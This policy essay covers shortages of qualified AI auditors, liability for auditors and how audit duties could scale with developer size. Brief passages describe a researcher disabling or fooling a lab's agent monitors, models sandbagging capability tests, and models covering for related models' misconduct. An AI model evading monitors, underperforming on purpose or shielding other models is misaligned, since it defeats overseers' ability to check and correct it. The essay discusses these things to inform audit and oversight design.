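The European Union faced a similar shortage with medical devices. After the scandal over Poly Implant Prothèse's breast implants, it adopted a stricter regulation in 2017. Manufacturers needed new certificates for most devices above the lowest risk class, and the notified bodies that issue them had to requalify under tougher rules. The regulation was due to apply from May 2020, but the EU postponed it to May 2021 because of the pandemic. Only about 20 notified bodies had qualified by then.

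Manufacturers could keep selling devices under old certificates until May 2024 at the latest. When the European Commission proposed a further delay in January 2023, it said there were about 22,800 old certificates, most of which would expire in the first five months of 2024. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 new certificates. The notified bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024.

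They would have had to issue about 1,100 certificates a month to replace every old one in time, but they expected to issue about 260. These figures overstate the gap somewhat, because manufacturers were dropping some products and one new certificate can cover several devices, but no plausible correction would have closed it.

The EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. National authorities had also agreed on how to let some devices stay on sale after their certificates expired. The last devices approved under the old rules will therefore stay on the market for more than eleven years after the EU decided those rules were too weak.

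To benefit from the delay, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign an agreement with one by September 2024. Companies that had done nothing lost the right to sell. An AI law could copy this by excusing a late audit only if the developer had signed with an assurer by a set date and given the assurer the access it needed.

Supply grew in response to the shortage, from about 20 qualified notified bodies in 2021 to about 50 by 2025. Certificates increased more slowly than the number of bodies because a newly qualified body still had to hire reviewers and learn the new rules.

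### Assessors for American defence contractors

The US Defense Department had a similar problem with its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Contractors had been vouching for their own protection of sensitive information, and many had not taken the measures they claimed. The first version of the scheme, released in January 2020, would have required nearly all of the department's suppliers, more than 200,000 companies, to get certified by an outside assessor.

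In November 2021 the department withdrew that plan. Under the version now in force, most suppliers assess themselves. The department expects 76,598 suppliers to need an outside certificate for the middle of three levels, which has 110 security requirements. It estimates that a certificate costs a small company about $105,000, including later yearly confirmations.

Roughly 80 firms were authorised to issue these certificates in late 2025. A certificate lasts three years, so once the scheme is fully running, firms will have to issue about 25,500 a year. Eighty firms would each have to complete more than six assessments a week, and every assessment needs at least two certified assessors. The department expects to take about seven years to bring in all the companies, which leaves time for the number of assessors to grow.

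The department phased in the requirement. Self-assessments became a condition of some contracts in November 2025, and outside certificates were due to follow a year later. Officials may still delay the certificate until a contract comes up for extension. These are reasonable ways to ration assessors, but letting the majority assess themselves brings back the practice the scheme was meant to end.

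Both precedents involved thousands of companies or products. An AI mandate would cover perhaps eight developers, so it would be short only a few dozen people, which is much easier to fix with money. But nobody can yet train an assessor to detect sandbagging reliably, because even the specialists mostly fail at it, whereas a notified body can train an engineer to review hip implants from a settled body of knowledge.

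### Deadlines, recruits and shared tools

Illinois has given assurers until 2028 to prepare. Deadlines could also vary by subject. A legislature could require an audit of records and release decisions first, since accountants can do most of that work, and add assessments of biology or deception later as specialists become available. Until then, the auditor's opinion would have to state clearly that nobody had assessed the model's abilities.

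Academics are an obvious source of recruits. METR has recently hired from leading doctoral programmes and turned some of its contractors into full-time staff. Training recruits takes time as well as money. If 30 experienced assessors each spent a fifth of a year supervising a newcomer, the field would lose six person-years of audit work that year, in the hope of gaining far more later. Universities could ease this by letting staff spend a few months at a time on an assessment, as Apollo's four-month pilot would allow.

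Developers employ far more people with the right skills. 金融界 reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed an open letter in July warning that AI may already be developing faster than people can control. If one in twenty of them became an assessor, the field would gain 65 people. Many would take a large pay cut, and conflict-of-interest rules would temporarily keep them from assessing their former employers, but recruiting from developers is the quickest way to get assessors who already know how frontier training works.

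Shared tools save assurers from each building their own. METR has published Hawk, its software for running evaluations at large scale, and at least one government unit uses it. The UK government set aside £11 million for new assurance methods, with the first applications due in spring 2026. Shared software makes tests easier to run but helps much less with deciding what the results mean. If every assurer relies on the same tool, they will also all miss the same problems.

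### Protection from lawsuits

A developer can sue an assurer, claiming that a report revealed trade secrets, and people who relied on the assurer's opinion can sue if it was wrong. A small organisation could not survive either kind of lawsuit. If an accident caused $10 billion of damage and a court held the assurer responsible for 1% of it, the assurer would owe $100 million, more than METR raised in its record six months of fundraising. Unlimited liability would therefore leave the work to large firms that can get insurance, and some of those might also decline it.

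Full protection from lawsuits might draw more people into the field, but it would remove much of the penalty for being lenient. In the earlier example, leniency was worth $1.5 million to the assurer and had an expected cost of $1 million. If lawsuits made up half of that cost, full protection would reduce it to $500,000.

Capping liability for honest mistakes is a better compromise. German law caps the liability of a listed company's auditor for ordinary negligence at €16 million. After Wirecard collapsed, Germany removed the cap for gross negligence by these auditors. A similar rule for AI would protect an assurer that followed the audit standard and missed something, but not one that signed off without checking. The rule would need an audit standard, because without one courts would have no agreed measure of careful work.

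Assurers also need protection when their findings are unfavourable. The law could bar a developer from suing over a report if the assurer followed the agreed rules on confidential material. People who test public models without an invitation may also break a company's terms of use and lose their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that companies promise not to sue or ban researchers who test models this way in good faith. That would increase the supply of outside testing at almost no cost, although these testers would see only what any customer can see.

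A safe harbour for developers, like the one in the first draft of SB 813, would increase demand for audits. Assurers are already in short supply, so developers would wait longer to be audited.

### AI systems that do audit work

AI could in principle do more than any other remedy to ease the shortage, since a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. It has had mixed results in tests with planted faults. Anthropic's pooled agents solved its 2025 auditing game 42% of the time, and in 2026 the best tool in AuditBench found the hidden behaviour in 58% of attempts.

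How useful a 58% success rate is depends on whether the agent misses the same faults every time. If it has a 58% chance of finding any given fault on each attempt, five attempts will find that fault almost 99% of the time, and running the agent repeatedly is a cheap solution. But if it always finds the same 58% of faults and never finds the rest, five attempts are no better than one. The AuditBench results are closer to the second case, because success varied so much with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Running more copies of the same agent is therefore unlikely to be enough.

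AI also does badly at the auditing skills in shortest supply. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Earlier that year, METR found that AI agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary than at engineering. An auditor who suspects that a company or its model is hiding something has to anticipate an adversary.

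A METR researcher's work inside Anthropic this year is a good example of what people can still add. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and tried to get past the software Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors. But METR concluded that they would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. It took one person some weeks to find both the weakness and the reason it mattered less than it seemed.

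AI is more useful for reading, which takes up a large part of an assessment. Suppose that half of the 64 person-years goes on reading transcripts and records, and that AI does this reading while people spend a fifth of the original time checking it. The total falls to about 38 person-years, which the 40 person-years in the earlier example would cover. If the summaries are unreliable and people need three-fifths of the original time, the total is still about 51. The Hugging Face investigators had to check well over a thousand pages of AI analysis, which suggests that the higher figure is more realistic for now.

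Assurers working inside a company will find it easiest to use that company's own model, as those investigators did. But that model might overlook behaviour that it would engage in itself, or cover up misbehaviour by a model it recognises as related. The company also controls how its model is trained, so an assurer who suspected the company of cheating could hardly rely on the model.

Using a rival's model would mean sending one developer's secrets to another. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, avoids this if the assurer runs it on the developer's premises, but it will usually be less capable than the model under examination. The open-weight model could still reread a sample of the transcripts that the company's model has read. The assurer could also add some altered transcripts to test whether the company's model reports them. A model that reported every altered transcript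 might still not report real misconduct by a copy of itself, so people would have to read the most important records.

### Whether mandates should wait

People who want to delay mandates argue that a requirement nobody can meet properly is worse than none, because it would give the public confidence in weak audits and favour whichever firms exist when it starts. New York City's hiring law is some evidence for this view. The two precedents are stronger evidence, because in both cases a government announced a requirement, found too few assessors and retreated.

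The opposing argument is that if governments wait for enough auditors before requiring audits, those auditors will never appear. Few people will spend years learning to audit frontier models if developers can end the work whenever they like, and few investors will fund a firm with no guaranteed customers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model". On this view, Europe has about 50 notified bodies for the new device rules because the law made manufacturers hire them.

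Recent growth in AI evaluation doesn't show that a voluntary market will produce enough people to look for dangers that developers would prefer not to find. METR and Vals AI both raised their money by August 2026, before Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators and before the White House Accord, so the supply of evaluators can grow without a mandate. But METR's money came from donors, who can't support a whole industry, and Vals AI's came from investors who expect companies to pay for tests of how well AI does useful work.

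The case for waiting is much stronger against a mandate that starts immediately and covers everything than against one passed now with a later start. If assurers can supply 40 person-years today, they would need to grow by about 27% a year to supply 64 in two years. That rate is slightly slower than the growth the UK government hopes for across its whole market, and far slower than Vals AI's growth. METR's trouble with hiring suggests that growing this fast would be difficult but not impossible.

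Developers and assurers also have to believe that the deadline will hold. A medical device company that paid early for its new certificate saw slower competitors get several more years to obtain theirs. A developer that expects a similar extension will put off hiring an assurer, and assurers will put off hiring staff. A legislature could set a definite date for a modest duty and add the harder assessments only when a public body confirms that enough qualified people are available. It would have to stop developers from influencing that decision, because a company that wanted to avoid the harder assessments could create a shortage by hiring assessors away.

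## Scaling requirements to the size of the developer

The usual reason for a legislature to ask less of small developers is cost, though doing so also reduces the demand for scarce assurers. Much of the work in an audit doesn't depend on the size of the company. An assurer needs about as many volunteers and virologists to run an uplift trial for a laboratory of 40 people as for one of 4,000. An AAL-2 audit starts at roughly $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year and 5% for one that earns $20 million.

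Financial audits follow the same pattern. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2006 that the smallest public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while the largest paid 13 cents, according to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*. Fees are only part of the cost. A biotechnology company quoted in GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) expected a stricter audit to add $500,000 to its fees and $400,000 to its internal costs. In a small AI laboratory, the same people probably do the safety work and answer the assurer's questions.

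Brundage and colleagues warn that start-ups unable to afford even a limited audit might not launch products at all. They add that the burden depends on the audit's criteria as well as its assurance level. A cheap audit with demanding criteria can cost a company more overall than an expensive audit with lax criteria if the company has to change how it works to pass.

### Six possible yardsticks

| Yardstick | How cheap it is to measure | What it misses | How a developer could game it |
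|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Very cheap, from the accounts | Laboratories that live on investors' money; models given away free | Delay billing; move the laboratory into a separate company |
| Staff | Very cheap, from the payroll | A small team with a huge computing cluster | Use contractors or AI agents |
| Training compute | Cheap for the developer; harder for an outsider to confirm | Efficient training; computing power used when the model answers | Stop just short of the line; train on a larger model's outputs |
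| Measured capability | Expensive | Abilities that the tests don't draw out | Make the model underperform on the tests |
| Number of users | Cheap for a hosted service; nearly impossible for downloaded models | Internal use; the single user who wants a weapon | Sell through resellers and count each as one user |
| Distance from the state of the art | Moderate, if people agree on the benchmarks | Specialised models; leaders' unreleased models | Score badly on the chosen benchmarks |

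Measured capability is closest to what a regulator cares about, but a developer learns it only after training the model. The developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, so it has time to hire an assurer. Brundage and colleagues think this predictability, along with ease of administration, helps explain why regulators tend to prefer compute, revenue and spending.

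However, compute has become a worse proxy. Early rules focused on pre-training, the first and formerly dominant stage of training. Developers now get much of the improvement in their models from reinforcement learning and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. Illinois counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) towards its threshold, but not the computing power a model uses to answer.

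Fixed and relative thresholds also become outdated in different ways. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, including many that are no longer remarkable. A threshold based on distance from the state of the art can come to cover too few. A model that needed an audit in 2026 could drop out of scope by 2028 because its rivals had improved, even though it would help someone build a weapon as much as before.

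Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They acknowledge that a slowdown in progress would leave very few systems in scope. They also suggest separate thresholds for particular dangers, because a model trained on specialised data could be dangerous in one field and still do badly on general benchmarks. Setting those thresholds at a fixed level of ability would also fix the ageing problem.

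### The thresholds in current laws

The American state laws classify developers by compute and revenue. A "frontier developer" trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates makes it harder for a company to avoid the revenue threshold by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary. Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists the same figures in the Illinois, California and New York laws, and in a Connecticut law that protects whistleblowers. New York adds a requirement of more than $100 million in computing costs, according to Levi and colleagues.

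| Law | Threshold for the main duties | Main duties | What smaller developers owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, risk summaries, yearly audit from 2028 | Above 10²⁶ operations, a basic transparency report and incident reports |
| California, SB 53 | The same | Safety framework and a fuller transparency report | Above 10²⁶ operations, a high-level transparency report |
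| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption | Assessing and reducing systemic risks | Simplified compliance where proportionate |

The state laws require very little of developers in the lower tier. The California Assembly committee that analysed SB 53 noted that the bill set no particular standards even for the fuller disclosures. In Illinois, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold must publish details such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not an assessment of the model's risks. It must also report serious incidents and may not mislead people about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause in the Illinois General Assembly's text names only large frontier developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a smaller one that ignored these duties.

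The revenue test is also slow. A developer whose revenue passes $500 million in February 2028 doesn't qualify as large until January 2029, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. The developer then has 90 days to hire an auditor, so it could sell its models at that scale for more than a year before hiring one.

Akerman, a law firm, estimates that SB 315 covers perhaps a dozen companies. That is probably what legislators intended, but the wording could include others. The compute total includes the original training run as well as any fine-tuning, and the revenue doesn't have to come from AI. On one reading, a bank with $500 million in revenue that fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model would become a large frontier developer and need a yearly audit. A court might well reject that reading, but a short amendment would avoid the expense of litigating it.

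Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. If they are right, the revenue threshold will soon be the main limit on the number of audits. California has partly planned for this by requiring its Department of Technology to assess every year whether the definitions need updating, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains.

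Europe's compute threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice, assumed that its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider raising it, adding tests based on capability, and giving providers a quick way to argue that a model above it should not be covered.

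### Europe's relief for smaller companies

The AI Act has always made some allowance for small and medium-sized companies. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, extended much of that allowance to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as companies that are too big to count as small or medium-sized, but have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million.

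Smaller providers get simplified documentation templates that notified bodies must accept, more proportionate expectations for quality management, priority access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised trial schemes) and lower caps on fines. Most of this relief concerns high-risk systems. For frontier models, the code of practice says only that simplified compliance should be possible for smaller providers where proportionate, with exemption from some reporting as an example. The code ties the depth of a risk assessment to the risk itself. This division is sensible because it can reduce a small company's paperwork without exempting it from testing.

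The definition is less sensible for AI laboratories. A company has to meet only one of the two financial limits, so a laboratory with 300 staff, no sales and €2 billion in the bank would qualify as a small mid-cap, provided it wasn't part of a larger group.

### Whether size tracks danger

That laboratory illustrates the main objection to size-based tiers, that a company's revenue is a poor indicator of what its models can do. Three hypothetical developers show how far this problem extends under the Illinois law.

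The first developer has 40 staff and $20 million in revenue, and has trained a model that matches the leading companies' models in biology. It must produce the basic transparency report if training took more than 10²⁶ operations, but it has no obligations if it found a more efficient method and used fewer. It doesn't need an auditor in either case.

The second developer releases an open-weight model, earns almost nothing from it and can't count the users. People who download it can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. Even if the company were large enough to need a yearly audit, the auditor might arrive months after the release, when a bad finding could no longer change much.

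The third company has raised $5 billion from investors, sells nothing, and uses its model only for its own research. Illinois requires a transparency report when a developer makes a model available to others, so this company would publish none. It also wouldn't have to send the state summaries of risks from internal use, because that duty applies only to large developers and the company has no revenue. It would have to report a serious incident, but nobody outside the company would have checked whether one was likely.

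Defenders of the revenue line can reply that such companies are rare, because training a frontier model is expensive. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Few companies with $20 million in revenue can spend that. The dozen or so large developers therefore probably have nearly all the most capable models, and it makes sense to send scarce assurers to them first.

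This is a good argument for expecting few exceptions, but it undermines the case for exempting them. A company that has just spent $140 million on training can afford a $1 million audit, which would add about 0.7% to the bill. Its revenue is a poor guide to what it can pay. The case for exemption gets stronger as computing gets cheaper, because if the same training run cost $14 million, the audit would add about 7%.

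A developer's revenue or user numbers are reasonable measures of the risk from data leaks or bad medical advice, because a faulty product harms more people if more people use it. They work badly for biological weapons, where one user could be enough, and for loss of control, which can happen without any customers.

The simplest fix would be to apply the full duties to any developer above the compute line that has either $500 million in revenue or a large amount of spending or investment. This would cover the third company and, if the amount were low enough, the first company in the version where it trained above 10²⁶ operations. New York's $100 million test doesn't do this, because developers must meet it in addition to the other two conditions. The open-weight case instead needs a check that the developer must complete before release. The developer that stayed below 10²⁶ operations is the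 hardest to cover, and only a test of capability would identify it.

### What exempting small companies did in American finance

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the management of every public company to assess its internal controls over financial reporting. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to that assessment, but many smaller companies are exempt. Those with less than $75 million in shares held by the public never had to comply, because regulators kept postponing the requirement until Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010. In 2012, Congress also exempted "emerging growth companies" for up to five years. These are now companies with revenue below $1.235 billion that meet certain other conditions.

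In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission added an exemption for companies with less than $100 million in revenue, partly to help biotechnology firms that spend years developing a product before they sell anything. The exemption doesn't apply once a company's publicly held shares are worth $700 million or more. An AI law could use a similar limit to avoid exempting a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell, though the limit would have to be based on funding or spending if the laboratory's shares weren't publicly traded.

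The exemption saves companies money. GAO found that among 98 companies that lost it between 2019 and 2023, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies paid their auditors to help them prepare. GAO warns that its sample doesn't represent all companies. In an older study, fees rose by more than 50% among companies that became subject to the rule between 2004 and 2007. Some exempt companies say they spend the savings on research.

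The evidence on errors is mixed. GAO examined 100 cases in which a company had to correct its published accounts. Among the exempt companies, 73% reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses in them, compared with 59% of the others. With 56 companies in one group and 44 in the other, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission for 2014 to 2016 cover many more companies:

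| Type of company | Exempt from auditor attestation? | Average share making a material correction each year |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller companies, excluding emerging growth companies | Yes | 2.5% |
| Middle-sized companies | No | 2.7% |
| Largest companies | No | 1.5% |
| Emerging growth companies | Yes | 4.0% |

The smaller exempt companies did about as well as the middle-sized ones that had to comply. Emerging growth companies did clearly worse, but they are younger, and young companies may make more mistakes whether or not an auditor checks their controls. The figures can't show how many errors attestation would have prevented, but it wouldn't have prevented all of them. One study in GAO's review found that auditors had given an early warning at only 34% of the companies that later corrected their accounts, and had given the rest a favourable opinion on their controls.

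Several studies found that exempt companies, known as emerging growth companies, had to sell their shares more cheaply when they went public, which suggests that investors were less sure what they were buying. For a similar reason, a small AI developer that sells to banks or hospitals might decide to pay for an audit even if the law doesn't require it.

Some companies stayed small on purpose. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that companies below the $75 million threshold invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) found that unusually many companies were just below several similar thresholds.

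AI developers would probably do more to stay under the compute threshold than the revenue threshold. A company with a 50% profit margin would lose $1 million in profit by turning away $2 million in sales, so avoiding a $1 million audit wouldn't justify turning away much more than that. The wish to avoid publishing a framework or an embarrassing audit report might be a stronger motive for limiting revenue. By contrast, stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations reduces performance very little and exempts the developer from the Illinois law entirely.

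### A graded scheme

A jump from no audit to a full one encourages developers to avoid the threshold. A scheme with several steps would give them less reason to avoid each one. In the example below, the top two steps follow the recommendations of Brundage and colleagues. The lower two steps, including their prices and triggers, are illustrative.

| Step | Which developers | What happens | Cost of the check | Status |
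|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Those above 10²⁵ operations and more than a year behind the state of the art | The developer signs a statement of what it trained and how it did on standard biology and hacking tests | A few days of staff time | Illustration |
| Document review | The same, if a trigger applies | An assurer reads the test records and reruns a sample | $30,000–60,000 | Illustration |
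| AAL-1 | Those within a year of the state of the art | A limited audit | $300,000–600,000 | Proposed by Brundage and colleagues |
| AAL-2 | Those that came within three months of it in the past year | A deeper audit over several months | $1 million or more | Proposed by Brundage and colleagues; the three months are their example |

Under the scheme, the level of scrutiny does not depend on a developer's revenue or number of staff. A laboratory of 40 people that came within three months of the leading developers would need an AAL-2 audit, just as a large company in the same position would.

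A developer on the bottom step would move up to a document review if it planned to release a model's weights, if it had a serious incident, or if one of its models scored above a set mark on the standard tests. If the reviewer found signs of a dangerous ability, the developer would need an AAL-1 audit however far behind the leaders it was. This rule would cover a specialised biology model that scores poorly on everything else. Each check would have to finish before the model's release, or before wide internal use if the developer had no plans to release it. A developer could move down again after a year with none of these triggers.

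Reviewing developers' documents before deciding which ones to audit saves a lot of money. Suppose 200 developers are more than a year behind the leaders. AAL-1 audits for all of them would cost about $90 million at the middle of the price range. Document reviews for all 200, followed by AAL-1 audits for the 20 that looked worrying, would cost about $18 million. This approach is only safe if the reviewers pick the right 20. If they missed a quarter of the dangerous models, nobody would look at those models again until something went wrong.

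Self-declaration is the weakest step, as the US Defense Department found when its suppliers vouched for their own security. Spot checks would help if the penalties were high enough. If a false declaration saves a developer a $45,000 review and inspectors check 5% of declarations, the penalty must exceed $900,000 to make lying unprofitable, even if every inspection exposes the lie. Illinois sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation, but that penalty doesn't apply to small developers.

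Any set of thresholds will sometimes misclassify a company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators with technical knowledge could quickly exempt companies that a rule covered by mistake. They also want thresholds that regulators can change over time, since a measure that works today may not work in a year. Regulators would need the same power to move a company into a stricter category, or exceptions could only loosen requirements.

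### Reducing the cost for small developers

If the depth of an assurer's review depends on how dangerous a system is, small developers need help paying for the review. Europe's simplified templates are the main measure already in law, but they save developers time without much reducing the assurer's work.

Developers could also share the fixed costs of an audit. Suppose an AAL-1 audit costs $450,000, with $250,000 spent on designing the tests and recruiting people for a control group, and $200,000 on examining the particular model. Five developers that split the cost of the same tests and control group would pay $250,000 each. The European code encourages providers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, but it doesn't describe this arrangement. The assurer would have to keep each developer's results from the others, and a flaw in the shared tests would affect all five opinions.

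A small company that builds on another developer's model could rely on the audit of that model and pay only for a check of its own changes. The closest published rule is in the European code, which exempts a model from outside testing if it is similarly safe to a suitable reference model. Any broader arrangement is still hypothetical. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so the second assurer would have to retest them, and repeat the biology tests if the new training data included biology. It would also need to read the first assurer's full report, which the original developer may not want to show to a customer. If the original developer changed its model, the first opinion could lapse, along with every opinion that relied on it.

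Neither method saves enough for a small laboratory that trains its own frontier model. A public fund could pay part of the laboratory's audit fee using a levy on the largest developers. Those developers would object, with some justification, to paying for their competitors' audits, but they also stand to lose if a small competitor causes a disaster that turns the public against the whole industry.

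Giving new companies more time to comply is even cheaper, and Illinois allows them 90 days. American securities law gives emerging growth companies five years, which would be far too long in AI because a laboratory could train several generations of models before its first audit.
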